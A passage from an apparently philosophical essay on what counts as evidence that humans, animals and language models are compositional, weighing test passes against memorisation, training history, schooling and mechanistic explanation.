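After a pass, the probability that the system is compositional is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95, for the left-hand column and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.3), or 0.6, for the right-hand column. The test, the result and the rule for judging them are the same, but the pass in the left-hand column should change our minds far more. Failures also differ in weight, so anyone who thinks a network's pass means little because it had many other ways to pass should also take its failure as weaker evidence against compositionality.

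Researchers' estimate of how likely a system is to pass a test without compositionality depends partly on what they know about its memory and past exposure. A language model can store far more text than a person, and its training data may include the test questions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that such models differ from Block's imagined machine, which takes every reply from a stored list, because they write new text and can memorise only a limited amount. But the models can still score well by using superficial patterns that happen to correlate with the right answers.

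Ancestry affects the starting probability. If we already know that most people are compositional, we can expect the next person to be too, because they have a similar brain. With a starting probability of 0.9, the weak test in the right-hand column would raise it only to 0.93, so nearly all of our confidence would come from what we believed beforehand. Ancestry can't show that people in general are compositional, because we assumed that in setting the starting probability.

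The defence justifies asking for better evidence about a language model, but that evidence need not come from inspecting its mechanism. A test that excluded shortcuts would move the model into the left-hand column, and inspection is another way to rule them out. Repeating the weak test could also work, since seven passes would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.94 if the tests were independent. Public benchmarks rarely are, because a model trained on the answers to one may well have been trained on the answers to the others.

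### Schooling and unknown histories

The defence assumes that people have few other ways to pass, and their smaller exposure to language supports this. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model is trained on trillions. The model's exposure is at least ten thousand times greater, so a person has much less to memorise from.

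But nobody records people's practice, and some of it happens at school, where lessons in arithmetic, grammar and sometimes programming train children to apply rules to new cases. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether any task falls outside a person's lifetime of experience.

Schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people, including French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults, had to spot the odd shape in a group. The Himba adults had no formal education and no words for geometric shapes. A model that encoded each shape as a list of properties, such as symmetry, matched people better than the neural networks did. But the Himba adults had spent their lives speaking a language, which is practice at combining parts.

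If someone has already met the exact test sentence, they may answer from memory, so a correct answer tells us little about whether they are compositional. But practice at combining other words may explain how they became compositional without giving any reason to doubt that they are. The same is true of a network that has practised on many invented languages. Critics who dismiss a network's success because it needed practice should therefore say why human practice is different.

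Animal histories vary even more. A wild Japanese tit may have heard thousands of calls that nobody recorded, while some laboratory animals have lived under almost complete control. In one experiment, newborn chicks grew up without seeing any movable objects. They then saw a virtual object turn through only 11.25 degrees, and later recognised it from new angles just as well as chicks that had seen it turn all the way round. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence against explaining the ability with neural networks. Pereplyotchik replies that evolution could have given the chick a network that was in effect already trained. Controlled rearing can't rule this out, because it only excludes learning during the chick's life.

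Which column of the table a system belongs in therefore doesn't depend on whether it is human, animal or artificial. Researchers know the complete training history of a small network they trained from scratch. Where exposure is concerned, its success may therefore deserve more trust than an adult human's, while the success of a commercial language model with secret training data deserves less.

When a system's learning history is unknown, experimenters can measure how it learns during the experiment. Vegner and colleagues explain that a systematic learner should need training in proportion to the number of concepts, while an unsystematic learner's needs should grow exponentially. If the sentences of Evans's language had a third position with ten possible words, the rule speaker would have to learn thirty words instead of twenty, and the list speaker a thousand sentences instead of a hundred.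 Experimenters could make this comparison using invented words for people, pictures for animals and either for networks. It would show whether the system reuses parts when it learns, but not whether it does so afterwards.

### What the judgement is for

How much evidence is enough also depends on what the evidence is for. A company may need to predict whether a model will handle customers' requests. Thousands of tests on realistic requests may be more useful for this than a diagram of the model's circuits. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who are strict about explanation, agree that behavioural measures suit this kind of prediction.

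Mechanism matters for prediction when conditions change. Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer that learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan to predict the next turn very accurately. Researchers found that the street map implied by its behaviour included impossible roads. When they forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. The detours revealed a problem that a test on ordinary journeys would have missed.

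Explaining why a person, animal or machine succeeds takes more evidence than showing that it does, and the standard is the same for all three. To say that a person understood a new sentence because their mind is compositional is to make a causal claim, which needs evidence that can distinguish between possible causes, such as evidence from learning, errors or brain studies. Familiarity with human behaviour can't replace that evidence. We may be more confident that a stranger will understand "the octopus bought an accordion" than that a new model will, and still be able to explain the model's success in more detail.

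Evidence of compositionality does little to settle whether a system thinks. Marr's cash register may combine digits by a rule, but nobody supposes that it has thoughts about prices. Camp would also ask whether a creature can think about absent things, and others may require perception or goals. Millière and Rathkopf's warning is most relevant here, because if the definition of thought includes being made of living cells, no experiment on a computer could count as evidence that the computer thinks, and the question is no longer empirical.
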